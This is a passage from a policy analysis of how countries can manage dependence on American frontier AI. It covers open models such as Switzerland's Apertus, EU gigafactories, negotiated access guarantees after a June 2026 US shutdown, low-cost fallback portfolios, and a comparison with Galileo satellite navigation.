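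Switzerland shared a model instead. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Another country with enough chips could repeat or continue the work without asking Switzerland, which it could not do with Qwen or Llama.

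Apertus is small by current standards. Its larger version took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which a large gigafactory could perform in about two days. It cannot replace a frontier model for difficult work, but it is useful as a base for other models. AI Singapore built a version of its SEA-LION model on Apertus, so one public programme avoided the cost of training a base model by using another's, without a treaty between them.

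| Arrangement | Who could stop new chips | Who could stop the service or its updates | Who could stop the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Washington | Operators and European governments, and Washington for space that American clouds rent | European developers and their funders, since the programme includes no model |
| The supercomputer in India | Washington | Its operator and the Indian government | Whoever trains models on it |
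| Apertus | Washington | Nobody, for downloaded copies. Swiss institutions decide on updates | Swiss institutions and their funders |

Small states have mostly pooled advice so far. Yew and colleagues describe the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda prepared for a forum of 108 countries and presented at a UN summit in September 2024. It encourages small states to combine their demand and talent, which could help them get better prices or share engineers, but it doesn't provide chips or models. France has gone further by pursuing shared AI infrastructure with the UAE and India. Any such project that uses Nvidia or AMD chips would get the same result in the first column of the table.

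### Guaranteed access

If Washington can cut off chips regardless of what a buyer builds, the buyer might try to negotiate limits on when Washington will do so. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to seek standing assurances like those governments already use for energy and defence supplies. They also want the American AI export packages to include guarantees that buyers can enforce. The June shutdown gives some idea of how much protection each promise would offer.

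| Promise | What it might have changed in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published criteria for restrictions | Customers could have judged beforehand whether Fable 5 was at risk |
| Notice and consultation | Customers could have tested another model before losing the first |
| Exceptions for allies | Allied governments could have kept access, if Anthropic had been able to identify their users |
| Fallback purchase rights | A government could have bought an agreed substitute, such as chips or a model to run itself |
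| Remedies | Customers could have claimed compensation afterwards |

Advance notice of a cutoff would be the hardest promise to obtain, because if officials believe that criminals can use a model for cyberattacks, a month's notice would give the criminals another month to carry them out. An exception for allied cyber defenders should be easier to obtain. When Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, it could have included the cybersecurity agencies of Britain or Japan. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend schemes that preserve access for allied security agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure even when ordinary customers lose it.

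Even with a guarantee, Washington could still stop the chips, the service and the next model, so supply would not be neutral. The guarantee would only give Washington more to lose by doing so, and how much more depends on the form of the promise. A Commerce official can easily withdraw a letter. A treaty, or a contract that requires the US government to pay compensation, would be harder to abandon, but Washington would probably still insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave in June.

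Woodward and Rogoyski use Britain to show why even a well-equipped country might want such promises. The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 130 to 180. Britain can test models, adapt them and run its own, but it cannot use the £2 billion to buy assured access to American frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

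### A cheaper portfolio

For countries with less money than Britain, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a set of purchases that falls well short of building a frontier model.

| Purchase | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing its model |
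| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Companies neglecting a small market |
| Testing, and training people to run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

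A country that spent $100 million on computers, $5 million on each of two models and $20 million a year on testing and training would spend $210 million over five years. A single gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the computers would need replacing after a few years, but the gigafactory would still cost more even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

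The portfolio works only if organisations prepare to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to have two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and an open-weight model to fall back on. The US government adopted some of the same advice in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of how their systems operate.

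Two other studies support the emphasis on using AI over building it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (January 2026) concludes that countries need some domestic computing for essential functions, but that most cannot match the frontier and do not need to. The institute expects countries to fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. Woodward and Rogoyski also draw on the Carnegie Endowment's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (June 2026) for their account of India, which uses Indian-language models in health and education rather than trying to match the leading laboratories. They cite both studies for the view that successful programmes manage their dependence on other countries rather than end it.

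The two studies differ more in emphasis than in their conclusions. The institute warned about slow adoption five months before the June shutdown showed that adoption is also risky. A government that puts a foreign model into every hospital benefits more from AI but also loses more if the service stops. It therefore needs to expand its fallback as its use grows, which would make the portfolio more expensive.

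### What Galileo suggests

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the equipment to reduce accuracy. The EU went ahead with its own system, Galileo, which began service in December 2016. Russia and China also invested in theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries will duplicate a vital service even when a friend provides it, because they never fully believe the provider's assurances.

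Galileo also improved Europe's bargaining position before it was finished. Washington had opposed the project, but in 2004 it agreed with the EU to make the civilian signals of GPS and Galileo work together. Washington would have had little reason to negotiate if Europe had only complained about GPS. Ordinary phones now use both systems at once, so users gained a second supplier without having to switch.

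Galileo would pass the equivalents of the test's second and third parts, because Europe controls its signal and decides when to build the next satellites. It has had trouble with the first part. Europe lost the use of Russian Soyuz rockets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and its own Ariane 6 was late, so in 2024 it launched four Galileo satellites on SpaceX rockets.

Galileo is better evidence that Europe will build an alternative to American AI than that the alternative will catch up. Europe took more than 16 years after the Americans stopped degrading GPS to offer its own service. It could take that long because a navigation satellite lasts for more than a decade and the task barely changes. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and by the time Europe had finished a model to match Fable 5, American developers would probably have moved well ahead.

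### Better terms, or money spent on falling behind

Supporters of pooling can point to what other countries supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which TSMC depends on, and China processes many of the minerals involved. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to use such strengths to negotiate access. Together, these countries could ask for published rules and exceptions that none of them would get alone.

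This leverage is real but hard to use. If the Netherlands blocked exports of ASML's machines or spare parts, TSMC would eventually make fewer chips, including those for the gigafactories. But ASML also uses American components, which give Washington some control over its exports. The Dutch government, not the EU, issues the export licences, and the Netherlands was not among the 18 countries that had signed the joint purchasing agreement for gigafactories when bidding opened. Threatening to block exports might deter Washington from a long chip embargo, but would be useless against an order that takes effect in 90 minutes. As for revenue, Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June order overrode commercial interests.

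Sceptics object that Europe would spend the money and still be behind, and even GPPi expects greater independence to require more investment. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, although they think growth may be slowing. They also report that European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. The entire €30 billion for the gigafactories would pay for about one site comparable to the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE. For a poor country, spending on ordinary cybersecurity, such as installing patches and protecting passwords, would almost certainly improve safety today more than training a model.

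Singh and Sengupta express the underlying choice as a formula. They let *O* stand for a country's openness to foreign technology, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as it rises, and an exposure cost of *pO*, which grows steadily. If α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness between 0 and 1 is

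*O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

The June shutdown gave governments reason to raise their estimate of *p*, and a higher *p* lowers the best level of openness. A credible access guarantee would lower *p* and so raise that level. But the formula treats exposure as a single quantity, while a European data centre full of American chips is much more exposed to a slow embargo than to a sudden shutdown. There are also no reliable numbers to put into the formula.

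Much of the disagreement depends on what the gigafactories are for. They are likely to arrive late and be too small to train a rival to the best American models, but they would have more than enough capacity to run open models when a foreign service stops. Moonshot recommends a 64-chip cluster for Kimi K3. A large site could hold between about 600 and 1,500 such clusters, depending on how new its chips were, and so could give many European ministries a fallback.

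The purchasing contracts would have to allow for that use. Governments will pay for the equivalent of at most about a third of each site's computing equipment, and private customers will rent the rest. During a shutdown, those customers and the ministries would want more capacity at the same time. A right to take extra capacity in an emergency, at a price agreed in advance, would cost governments less than building spare sites. EuroHPC could negotiate that right without asking the US government.
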